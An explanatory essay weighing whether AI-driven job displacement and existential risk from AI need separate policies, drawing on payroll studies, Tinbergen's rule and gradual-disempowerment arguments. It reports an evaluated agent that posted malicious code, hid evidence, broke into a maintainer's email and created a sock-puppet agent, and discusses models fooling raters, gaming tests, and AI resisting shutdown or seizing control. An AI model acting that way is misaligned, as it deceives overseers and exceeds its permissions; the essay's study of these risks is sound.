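# Whether economic displacement from AI and existential risk from AI should be treated as separate policy problems

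## What are the two problems, and what would make them separate?

Artificial intelligence (AI) presents governments with two very different dangers. AI systems may take over work that people now do for a living, leaving many of them poorer. AI systems more capable than any human may also escape human control, which could lead to human extinction. Labour economists, trade unions and employment ministries study the danger to jobs, while AI researchers, a few specialised government institutes and the AI companies themselves study the danger of catastrophe. The two groups propose different laws, and many of their members think the problems should be handled separately. Others think separating them is a mistake, either because mass unemployment would make a catastrophe more likely or because both dangers involve people losing control over a world in which they are no longer needed.

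### Economic displacement

Economic displacement is the loss of jobs, wages or bargaining power when AI does work that people used to do for pay. It can happen without layoffs. For example, a firm whose chatbot answers half its customers' questions may keep all its staff but stop hiring. Something like this seems to be happening in American customer service. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, charts employment in that occupation by age from 2021 to 2026. Employment fell among young workers after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, while it held steady or rose among older workers.

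The chart uses data from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives the fullest analysis of this data. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms, up to June 2026, and sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% from November 2022 in the two most exposed fifths and rose about 10% in the other three. The paper's headline figure is that young people's employment in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as much as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other jobs rather than a fall in the exposed ones. In data to July 2025, the gap was 15%.

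Experienced workers show no comparable decline. Firms are hiring fewer beginners rather than letting more people go, and so far they have adjusted headcount, not base pay. The declines appear mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, not those where they use it as an aid. Employment grew by about 6% across the whole sample and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no economy-wide displacement. They also do not claim to have proven that AI is the cause. The gap narrows when they control for education, some of it predates generative AI, and it is weaker in national surveys. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which is hard to explain if high rates were the cause.

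The evidence from France is weaker. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that report heavy use of AI did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) gives a 28% drop in junior hiring for office jobs. These figures count people starting jobs, so they are not directly comparable with the American 19%, which concerns people holding jobs. Hiring can fall by a quarter with little change in headcount if fewer people leave.

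AI's total effect on employment is hard to determine because AI can replace workers but can also make them more productive, and so raise demand for their labour. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that nobody can yet say which effect is larger, since the record is short and few firms have adopted AI in earnest. Redundancy notices do not settle the question either. The first redundancies that employers attributed to AI were mostly in finance and IT, and DG Trésor warns that some employers cite AI to hide other reasons. As of late 2026, economic displacement is visible among people entering certain careers in certain countries, but not in employment as a whole.

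### Existential risk and alignment failure

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. The second would include a world in which people survive but never again decide anything important. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts extinction if companies use anything like current methods to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long held one of the more pessimistic positions in the field.

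These researchers worry most about reaching either outcome through alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The failure becomes catastrophic when people cannot stop or correct the system. One source of alignment failure is the way companies train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard technique, people rate a model's answers, and training then adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. A model can earn them by learning to be useful or by learning to fool the raters.

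*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a case that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, was evaluating an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. To complete its assignment, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence, broke into the maintainer's email, and set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable. The episode was an alignment failure but nowhere near a catastrophe, because people found out and could still shut the agent down.

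Frontier development is the training of the most capable AI models, as distinct from their deployment in workplaces. A call centre that installs a chatbot is deploying AI, while the company that trained the underlying model was doing frontier development if the model was among the best of its day. Displacement mostly happens after deployment, but the failures described above could cause a catastrophe before then. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's own models, covers an unreleased model and treats catastrophic harm as less likely through customers' use than through use inside the company. A law that kept AI out of call centres would not reduce the risk from use inside the company.

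Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the rating in February was "very low". Anthropic argues that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about should do little expected harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. If some misalignment does exist, it argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

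METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, checked the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, accepted the rating as their best guess, but mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

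A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November and concerns AI that does AI research. This time METR had extensive access to private data. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Christiano's warning seems to contradict all this. He told the Toronto audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" by late 2029. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and run things on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He has also given estimates for shorter periods. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover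 risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports one, and *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports a one-in-three chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there will be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. These two estimates are compatible because the first is for a takeover and the second is for AI capable of one, which may not use that ability.

These are Christiano's own judgements, not the result of a calculation that others could rerun. But he is well placed to make them, having led alignment research at OpenAI and run AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He also recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He and METR disagree less than it first appears, because METR assessed models that existed in July 2026, while he was talking about models that companies may build by 2029. Anthropic itself acknowledges that abilities may change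 suddenly as models grow, so a low rating for one generation can't be assumed to apply to the next.

### Governance capacity

Both dangers require governance capacity, which is a government's ability to notice a danger, agree on a response, pay for it and enforce it. Displacement is easier to notice, because a labour ministry can see it in monthly payroll records as it happens, even if the cause is disputed. Nobody has equivalent records for loss of control, and Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine or seize human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but a good score may only mean that training taught the model to game the test.

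Enforcement also differs, because an AI system could itself resist the government, while a ministry trying to reduce unemployment faces many opponents but only human ones. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) covers one of the Toronto lectures, in which Christiano described an AI system that recruits human allies and sets people with conflicting goals against one another. When the government then tries to shut the system down, an ordinary person cannot tell whether the culprit is AI, a technology company, or a government abusing its powers.

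### Four meanings of "separate"

People who say that jobs and catastrophe are "separate issues" may be answering any of four questions:

1. Do the two harms have different causes?
2. Do they need different policy tools?
3. Should different public agencies deal with them?
4. Should the people who campaign about them campaign apart?

There is a good argument that economic displacement and alignment failure are separate problems, because the rapid growth of AI's abilities leads to each through a different mechanism. Displacement happens when AI does what an employer wants more cheaply than a person would, while alignment failure happens when AI does something nobody wanted. A system that always followed instructions might even put more people out of work than one that didn't, because more firms would trust it.

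Two problems can have different causes without needing separate tools, agencies or campaigns. Floods come from too much rain and droughts from too little, but a reservoir helps with both. The two uses also conflict, because water stored against a drought takes up room that could hold the next flood. Anyone who planned for drought alone, on the ground that floods have a different cause, would eventually get someone killed in a flood.

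Whether two problems should go to separate agencies depends on more than whether their causes and tools differ. Inflation and bank failures have different causes, and central bankers use different tools on them. In 1998 Britain moved the supervision of banks from the Bank of England to a new regulator. In 2013, after a financial crisis, it gave much of the job back. The government had changed its view of how well two institutions share information and who acts when neither is clearly responsible for a problem, though the causes of inflation and bank failure had stayed the same.

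Whether a campaign should combine two problems depends on who would join and who would be put off. Many American campaigners against alcohol in the late nineteenth century also took up votes for women. The alliance brought the suffrage movement many organised supporters, but also the hostility of the brewers. Whether it was worthwhile has little to do with whether drunkenness and disenfranchisement had the same cause.

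### The test of separability

Of the four questions, the one about tools has the most exact answer, which comes from economics. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, in *On the Theory of Economic Policy* (1952), treated policy as a set of equations. A target is a quantity the government wants to move, such as unemployment. An instrument, or tool, is something it can set, such as a tax rate. Tinbergen's rule is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets, which is usually shortened to "each target needs its own tool." If a government has one instrument and two targets, it can set the instrument to hit the first target, but then it has no way to adjust for the second.

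A government that wants to reduce both hardship and the risk of catastrophe should expect to need at least two tools. The two problems are separable when each tool has little effect on the other tool's target, because the best policy on one problem then depends little on what the government does about the other. Needing two tools doesn't guarantee this, since any tool in Tinbergen's equations may affect any target. Where tools do affect each other's targets, the government has to decide how to set them all together.

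An invented example shows what is at stake. A government has two tools. One is income support for people who lose work. The other is licensing, under which a company needs official permission to train or release the most powerful models. One unit of support cuts hardship by 10. One unit of licensing cuts catastrophe risk by 4. The government wants to cut hardship by 40 and risk by 8. If neither tool affects the other target:

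10 × support = 40, so support = 4

4 × licensing = 8, so licensing = 2

Two ministries that never spoke to each other could get this right. Suppose now that each unit of support also raises risk by 1, for whatever reason. The equation for risk becomes:

4 × licensing − support = 8

Four units of support add 4 to the risk, so licensing has to remove 12 instead of 8, which takes 3 units instead of 2. Each unit of support therefore requires an extra quarter unit of licensing. A regulator who overlooked this and stayed at 2 units would achieve half the intended cut. Support could also reduce risk. If each unit lowered it by 1, one unit of licensing would be enough.

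In this version, the regulator has to know what the welfare ministry decided, but the ministry can still choose 4 units of support without consulting anyone. A finance minister, however, would look at the combined cost. Each unit of support now costs its own price plus the price of a quarter unit of licensing, so the government may want less support.

The results change more when the effects run both ways. If licensing eliminates jobs, and each unit adds 10 to hardship, the equation for hardship becomes 10 × support − 10 × licensing = 40. The two equations together then give 8 units of support and 4 of licensing, double what the separate ministries would have chosen. The ministries could still get there by taking turns. The welfare ministry starts at 4, the regulator responds with 3, the welfare ministry raises support to 7 to offset the new hardship, the regulator goes to 3.75, and the settings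 gradually approach 8 and 4.

This kind of step-by-step adjustment is tolerable for hardship because a government can raise next year's payments, though the delay is cruel to the people who wait. It is much harder to accept for catastrophe. While support is at 7 and licensing is still at 3, the government is cutting risk by 5 instead of 8, and an existential catastrophe during that time would leave nobody to make the next adjustment. The government therefore needs to consider side effects on risk in advance, even where it could safely leave side effects on hardship for later.

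Separability is a matter of degree, and the useful measure is how far the best setting of one tool moves when the other changes. If a unit of support raised risk by a hundredth of a unit, for example, the 4 units of support would call for an extra hundredth of a unit of licensing, which officials could reasonably ignore.

The test also leaves out competition for governance capacity. Suppose there are no side effects, but the legislature has the time and money for only 5 units of policy in total. If the government wants 4 units of support and 2 of licensing, somebody has to decide which to cut.

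Economists can estimate how a payment affects poverty, but nobody can directly estimate how the same payment affects the risk of losing control of AI, because there is no settled way to measure that risk. Anyone who claims that the payment does or does not affect the risk has to argue indirectly, from what it does to companies' incentives, voters' demands, or a government's power to act.

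## What is the case for handling them separately?

One reason to treat job loss and existential risk separately is that people who conflate them can end up answering the wrong question. This happened at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal supposed that Altman "may have had in mind the effect" on jobs, said this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

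The sentence comes from Altman's 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and was not about jobs. The post compares such machines with an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to arrive but unlikely to kill everyone. At the hearing, though, he took the question to be about employment. He called GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, "a tool, not a creature", and said it was good at tasks, not whole jobs. CNN (2023) reported his conclusion that he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be".

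Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, then said that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is". Altman replied, without mentioning extinction, that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

The AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone recalls in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that people all over Twitter mocked Senator Blumenthal. But Altman also didn't correct the mistake, and his reassurances did not address the warning that Blumenthal had quoted. Better jobs may well follow GPT-4, but that would not show that a far more capable successor would stay under human control. A senator who confused the two risks could have believed that an excellent plan for retraining workers also dealt with the threat to humanity's existence.

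The case for separate policies rests on five claims.

### The causes differ

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) offer terms for describing the difference in causes. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment when it pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. Displacement can occur even with perfect direct alignment, because a system can do what its operator wants while lowering workers' wages. That loss is an externality, a cost imposed on others without their agreement or compensation. Korinek and Balwit add that a system that displaces some workers may still be worth having if it creates enough value.

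Self-driving cars could cause harm either because engineers gave them the wrong goal or because they work as intended. In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) imagine a fleet that learns from a score for avoiding accidents, driving close to the legal speed, and riding smoothly. One day all the cars stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and cruise the highway empty, because carrying passengers kept them from a perfect score. The engineers had forgotten to include a rule that people should be able to use the cars. If the fleet had worked as intended, it would have put taxi drivers out of work. Under the paper's definitions, that harm belongs with the effect of combustion engines on the climate, because both come from people using a technology that does its job.

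How far greater reliability would speed displacement depends on how much checking it saves. Suppose a hundred clerks decide insurance claims, and a firm buys an AI system that drafts the decisions. Checking a draft takes half as long as deciding a claim from scratch. If the clerks have to check every draft, the firm needs fifty of them. If the system becomes reliable enough for them to check one draft in twenty, it needs three. The same thing could happen across the economy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than a hundred experts, expect that agents able to manage longer and more complex work reliably would accelerate disruption in the labour market. (Reliability at claims handling doesn't prove that a system is safe in other respects. It may only prove that the system is good at claims.)

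The objection is that the causes look more alike when traced further back. Korinek and Balwit describe a man called Mark who builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and the model makes politics more polarised. The model has failed at direct alignment if this dismays Mark, but only at social alignment if he doesn't care, even though the software and the harm are the same either way. A company that trains a model it may not be able to control also imposes an externality. Its owners keep the profits if all goes well, but everyone shares the loss if it doesn't, so here too the people who decide don't bear all the harm.

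The two problems also have a more practical connection, because replacing a worker with an AI system can increase the system's ability to do damage. Bengio and colleagues note that the danger from a misaligned system depends on where people deploy it, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. An AI agent that takes over an accountant's job will probably need the accountant's access to the bank account.

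None of this makes the immediate causes the same but, as with floods and droughts, one tool may still work on both.

### Either can happen without the other

Displacement without catastrophe is easy to imagine. AI might stop improving at about the level of a competent office worker, or companies might solve the alignment problem and sell obedient systems to every employer. Catastrophe without displacement needs more explanation, and *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gave an early one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote it when American unemployment was still high after the financial crisis and many people blamed automation.

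He thought they were wrong. Farmers had gone from 95% of the population to 2% in developed countries over four centuries, and the other 93% had not stayed unemployed. Automation had been steady for decades, so it could not easily explain why jobs lost in 2008 were failing to return. He suspected that something had gone wrong in the process of finding new work, and suggested monetary policy and labour regulation as possible causes.

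Yudkowsky gave a different reason for doubting that future AI would cause mass unemployment. He guessed that once an AI system could do most human work, it would also be able to improve itself, and would soon be far beyond human ability. Businesses take years to adopt a new technology, but that delay would not slow down a system rewriting its own code. So there would be no long period in which moderately capable AI crowded people out of the economy. Everyone would live well if the designers had got the AI right, but otherwise it would take people apart for their atoms, "after which human unemployment would be zero". He compared asking what superintelligence would do to the labour market to asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the United States and China.

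The essay makes a coherent case that a catastrophe needs no prior wave of job losses, but its forecast about timing has held up less well. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and that people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. AI well short of superintelligence has had time to spread through offices, and payroll data already show fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to it. Yudkowsky did not expect AI to add much to unemployment before 2028, and total employment is so far consistent with that. But governments now have to deal with the first signs of displacement while also trying to prevent a catastrophe, a combination that his scenario mostly leaves out.

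Two dangers can each occur alone and still be closely connected. Fires and earthquakes often occur separately, but in San Francisco in 1906, fire did most of the damage, partly because the earthquake had broken the water mains. Even Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, accepts that unemployment and extinction from AI could each happen without the other, though she considers them "basically the same issue" and expects them to arrive together.

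### Governments can learn from job losses

A welfare ministry can correct its payments from year to year, and it can also wait to find out who needs help. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns against guessing who that will be. Congress might, for example, have voted radiologists special wage or training subsidies that they turned out not to need. The article instead recommends making unemployment insurance work well for anyone who loses a job for any reason.

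Policymakers cannot manage catastrophic risk by waiting for harm and then responding, because the first proof that a model can escape control may come when it escapes. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise treats catastrophic and existential risks as a separate class, partly because their consequences are so hard to reverse.

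Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early on AI, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". The sensible response differs for the two problems. For job losses, it is often reasonable to collect data before designing elaborate policies, as long as a basic safety net is in place. For loss of control over AI, a government may have to take precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

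But job losses are less reversible than this suggests. When Yudkowsky cited four centuries of successful re-employment, the economist Tyler Cowen replied that Britain's industrial machinery got going in the 1770s or 1780s, but workers didn't see big wage gains until the 1840s. A weaver who was 20 in 1785 would have been 75 in 1840. A commenter on Cowen's blog objected that steam power spread only piecemeal until the 1830s, so machines may not be to blame for all of those bad decades, but whatever the cause, workers who died before the recovery didn't benefit from it.

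Governments today are not sure how to handle economic displacement better. Bengio and colleagues found that studies of retraining had mixed results, and that there was little data linking AI use in particular occupations to what happens to the workers in them. A government can learn from its mistakes only if it can tell which policy caused which result.

Companies and regulators can also learn something about loss of control before it happens by studying small failures, such as the agent that hid its tracks on GitHub. But small failures may be poor guides to large ones, and good results are hard to trust when models can recognise or game the tests. The two problems still differ despite these objections, because society can learn to handle economic displacement slowly, with great harm to some people along the way, but may never get to use what it learns from losing control of AI.

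### The tools and the experts differ

Bengio and colleagues discuss loss of control under "malfunctions" and jobs under "systemic risks", and the remedies they list have little in common. For loss of control, researchers are trying to detect worrying behaviour from a model's internal components, use some AI systems to oversee others, and write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is unlikely to subvert its controls. For jobs, the proposals include collecting better data on how firms use AI and favouring AI that creates new work for people. The two also require different expertise, since few people who study the internals of neural networks know how to run an unemployment office, and an expert on child benefit could add little to research on loss of control.

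The two problems also call for different kinds of intervention. Korinek and Balwit recommend taxing activities that do some harm but that society wouldn't want to stop altogether, and prohibiting those that do too much harm to allow. On their account, banning automation would be a mistake, but a government could tax excessive automation and give the revenue to workers who lose their jobs. A tax couldn't compensate people for extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the money.

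In *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026), the American writer Matt Bruenig argues that governments already have the tools to deal with displacement. He separates AI's direct effects, such as students using it to cheat, from its effects on how income and wealth are distributed. He thinks the direct effects are hard to predict and will probably each need their own solution, but the distributive effects need nothing new. Capitalist economies pay people for working and for owning things, and at any time a large part of the population can do little of either because they are children, old, or looking after someone. Americans already move from a job to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Bruenig proposes generous unemployment benefits, together with health care, child care, education and child allowances that don't depend on having a job. Taxes would pay for these, and public ownership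 of more of the economy would limit wealth inequality.

If Bruenig is right, we already know how to address displacement, while how to address loss of control is still a research question. That would be a good reason to assign them to different people. A welfare ministry could start work on displacement now, before anyone settles whether superintelligence is near.

Knowing which policies would help doesn't put them in place, however. When the magazine The Argument reissued the essay as *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, its editor added that whether Americans will use these tools is "another matter entirely". The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards agrees with Bruenig that the tools are familiar, but in Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* she calls the United States woefully unprepared for mass unemployment. Voters may not want the tools either. In a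 poll that Bruenig cites, 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, while 17% preferred direct income support. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes the many American proposals as "a soup, not a plan". Benefits also replace lost income but not the bargaining power that came with the job, because a person without an employer can't threaten to strike.

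The tools also overlap in places. Bengio and colleagues list slowing the pace of deployment as one way to protect workers, and restricting AI in critical settings as a way to reduce the risk of losing control. A hospital or a power company might experience these two measures as the same rule.

Governments can also separate the risks in the wrong way. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified alongside Altman, asked Congress for "different rules for different risks", by which she meant rules for particular uses of AI and not for the technology itself. Such rules would suit software for screening job applicants, but they would miss a model that its developer lost control of before anyone put it to use. A separate policy on catastrophe has to cover frontier development, or it will leave out much of the danger it is meant to address.

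### Joining them has costs

A bill that contains two policies can fail even when each would pass alone. In a legislature of 100 members, 60 might favour licensing powerful AI models and 60 might favour income support for people who lose work. If every member votes against any bill containing something they oppose, a joint bill gets only the votes of those who favour both parts, who may number as few as 20. A joint bill could also make people who have lost their jobs wait for help while legislators debate superintelligence.

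Combining the two problems could also produce a law that addresses jobs but not existential risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that AI safety advocates fear that taking up everyday concerns might push existential risk out of legislation altogether. This is plausible, because negotiators tend to give up the provisions with the fewest determined defenders, and many more voters worry about their own jobs than about security at AI labs. But this is a fear about future bills, not an example of one that failed this way.

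Combining the subjects could also change how people judge safety rules. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, predicts in *AI Policy & Labor Politics* that once jobs dominate the debate, everyone with another concern about AI will have to answer the question "but what does that mean in terms of jobs?" Many good safety rules, such as requirements to protect a model from theft or test it for deception, would save few if any jobs. If legislators passed them as part of a programme to protect employment, an auditor could fairly conclude that the rules had failed. The rules might also lose support as soon as unemployment fell, whether or not the models had become safer.

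A joint bill can also succeed where separate ones would fail. Suppose only 40 of the 100 members favour licensing and a different 40 favour income support. Neither bill passes alone, but if each group cares enough about its own half to accept the other, the joint bill gets 80 votes. Leicht himself observes in *AI & Jobs* that job disruption is one of the few effects of advanced AI that mainstream politicians can already grasp, and Transformer suggests that worries about jobs may put existential risk on the political agenda. Whether concern about jobs crowds out concern about catastrophe or encourages it depends on how voters and politicians behave, so arguments about the nature of the two dangers can't settle it.

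### Distinct, but perhaps not separable

The five claims give good reasons to treat the two problems as distinct. A government could replace every lost wage without having its AI systems under control, or control them perfectly and still have millions of people with no income. This view is hardest to defend in the extreme case where AI does nearly all work and people lose their influence along with their jobs. Even so, displacement is much closer to what Bengio and colleagues call "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for too many important decisions, than to the "active" kind, in which AI systems undermine human oversight.

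Whether the two problems can also be handled separately depends on whether the tools for one have side effects on the other. Alignment research, which is part of the case for separation, is a counterexample if it also makes AI more reliable at ordinary work. It would then help an insurance firm cut its clerks from fifty to three, and the welfare ministry would need a larger budget.

The effects in the other direction matter more. None of the five claims settles whether paying people who lose work, or not paying them, changes how companies build AI or how well a government can restrain those companies.

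## Can losing economic roles itself become an existential risk?

A job gives people some power as well as an income, because whoever depends on their work has a reason to keep them willing and able to do it. The case for treating displacement and existential risk separately focuses mainly on the lost income, which a government can replace. Several AI researchers argue that if AI took over nearly all work, humanity as a whole would lose the power that comes with its work and might never get it back. Displacement and existential catastrophe would then be early and late stages of one process.

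### An economy that doesn't need people

Critch and Krueger (2020) gave an early version of the argument in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They list "economic displacement of humans" among the social conditions that make an AI catastrophe more likely. By this they mean a world where AI has displaced people so thoroughly that most "have no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species", which is much more extreme than ordinary job loss.

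Even an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming is, in their words, "not yet a global threat to human survival". In their scenario, it becomes one through companies that run without people. The first might appear in finance or supply chain management, set up by idealists who want those industries to be more efficient. Later ones might mine, drill for oil and cut timber, and sell the materials to the other companies. If these companies could together maintain and expand an economy without people, people would have nothing to offer them and so couldn't influence them by refusing to trade.

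Losing economic roles could endanger humanity even if nobody builds a machine that wants to hurt people. A growing machine economy would use up resources and produce waste, and human bodies tolerate only a narrow range of conditions. Critch and Krueger expect these side effects to be dangerous unless the leading companies protect people for some reason other than what people produce. No single person or firm would have launched the whole economy, so nobody would have been responsible for checking that it was safe. Critch and Krueger propose finding ways to keep people, and AI systems that share human interests, economically relevant.

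Critch and Krueger leave out futures in which people survive but live less well than they might. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes one such future, in which people remain numerous and even prosperous but have no meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It calls this permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost, for good, any realistic means of regaining that influence. A country under foreign occupation has lost its influence, but its disempowerment is not permanent if its allies may yet liberate it.

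*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also classifies unemployment by whether recovery is possible. It lists mass unemployment from automation among catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allow recovery, and permanent disempowerment among existential risks. Anyone who wants to classify unemployment as an existential risk has to explain why people couldn't recover from it.

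### How people could lose power without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation of how this could happen. It describes humans losing influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. The paper argues that these institutions serve people because they depend on them. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and they make things people want because those workers spend their wages. Governments need people to pay taxes, fight wars, staff offices and accept their rule. Ideas also depend on people, since a belief that led all its followers to starve would disappear with them. In a later essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Jan Kulveit attributes most of civilisation's concern for human interests to people's usefulness.

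AI could remove institutions' need for human labour. When earlier machines took over some tasks, people could move to others, but an AI system that outperformed people at most mental work could shrink the role of human labour as a whole. Institutions would then have less reason to accommodate people, though they would not turn against them immediately.

Competition would make it costly to keep people involved in decisions. Suppose two banks use the same AI system to assess loans. One lets the system approve them within a second. The other has an employee review every decision, which takes a day and adds $50 to the cost. Most borrowers go to the faster, cheaper bank, and the other has to drop the review or lose its business. People then stop controlling credit without anyone having decided that they should. Generals could face the same choice if they feared that a rival army without human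 commanders would react faster.

Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in another. People without wages have less money to spend on political campaigns. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to them, and AI-generated media might persuade the public that handing over more decisions is progress. Kulveit complains that people who hear the argument keep expecting some other part of society to solve the problem. When he says people may lose economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says the state may stop caring, they answer that democratic culture will prevent it, and when he raises culture, they suggest an economic or political solution.

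Each of these answers is reasonable by itself, but we can't rely on all of them if one cause weakens all three safeguards. Suppose each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher. The real figures are unknown, but Kulveit argues that the three risks are closer to the second case than specialists in any one field tend to assume.

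In the worst version, as Jess Whittlestone summarises it in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the economy becomes so geared to AI that it stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. Alternatively, people might live comfortably without making any decisions.

Grace reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. She assumes AI agents that are better than people at everything, act independently and want the wrong things. Such agents would beat people at all the usual ways of getting what they want, including earning wages, investing, forming alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. Killing everyone would be only the most extreme way for the agents to get what they wanted. Grace thinks that if people lost only their jobs, the upheaval would be excruciating but probably wouldn't cause extinction. However, she finds it implausible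 that people could be unemployable and still compete with AI in political strategy and persuasion. She compares asking whether someone worries more about job loss or extinction to asking whether people wear seatbelts to avoid flying through the windscreen or to avoid dying.

Grace concedes that economic displacement and existential catastrophe can each happen without the other. She thinks people could lose their jobs and survive if AI cared about them in the right way, so her argument depends mostly on AI having the wrong goals. Unemployment is a symptom of being outcompeted, and a law that kept every worker employed would leave AI agents just as capable and their goals just as wrong. Kulveit and colleagues make the more unusual claim that humanity could lose control even if no AI system ever tried to seize it.

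### Having an income and having power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes several meanings of losing power to AI. As *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the paper, AI systems could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate people by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise humanity by playing the key role in deciding its future. A generous payment to everyone could prevent much of the incapacitation, because people could still buy what they needed, but it would not change who decides the future.

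Whittlestone points out that proposals for basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone without a work or means test, usually aim to give people without jobs enough money to live within the present system. Giving them power in a society where they have no jobs is a different problem. She suggests asking whether humanity should keep certain work for people, perhaps in politics, infrastructure and parts of the economy, because of the power that goes with it. A judge's job would then matter more than a warehouse worker's, even though the warehouse worker may need the wages more and a policy meant only to protect livelihoods would have no reason to prefer the judge.

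Joanna Bryson, who teaches AI governance at the Hertie School, thinks a basic income could leave people less safe. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (2025), she argues that employment gives workers security because someone depends on them. In her view, paying people while giving them less reason to find a role in society makes them "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants". A government that ran short of money could also stop the payments. Bryson would rather raise the minimum wage and enforce decent working conditions.

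Her remedy fits today's labour market better than a fully automated one. A higher minimum wage helps people whom employers still want to hire, but if a machine already does the work for less, it only widens the cost gap between worker and machine. Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Feudal landowners depended entirely on their tenant farmers and still took nearly everything the farmers produced beyond subsistence. Workers get power from being able to withhold something, which the tenants could not do because they had nowhere else to go.

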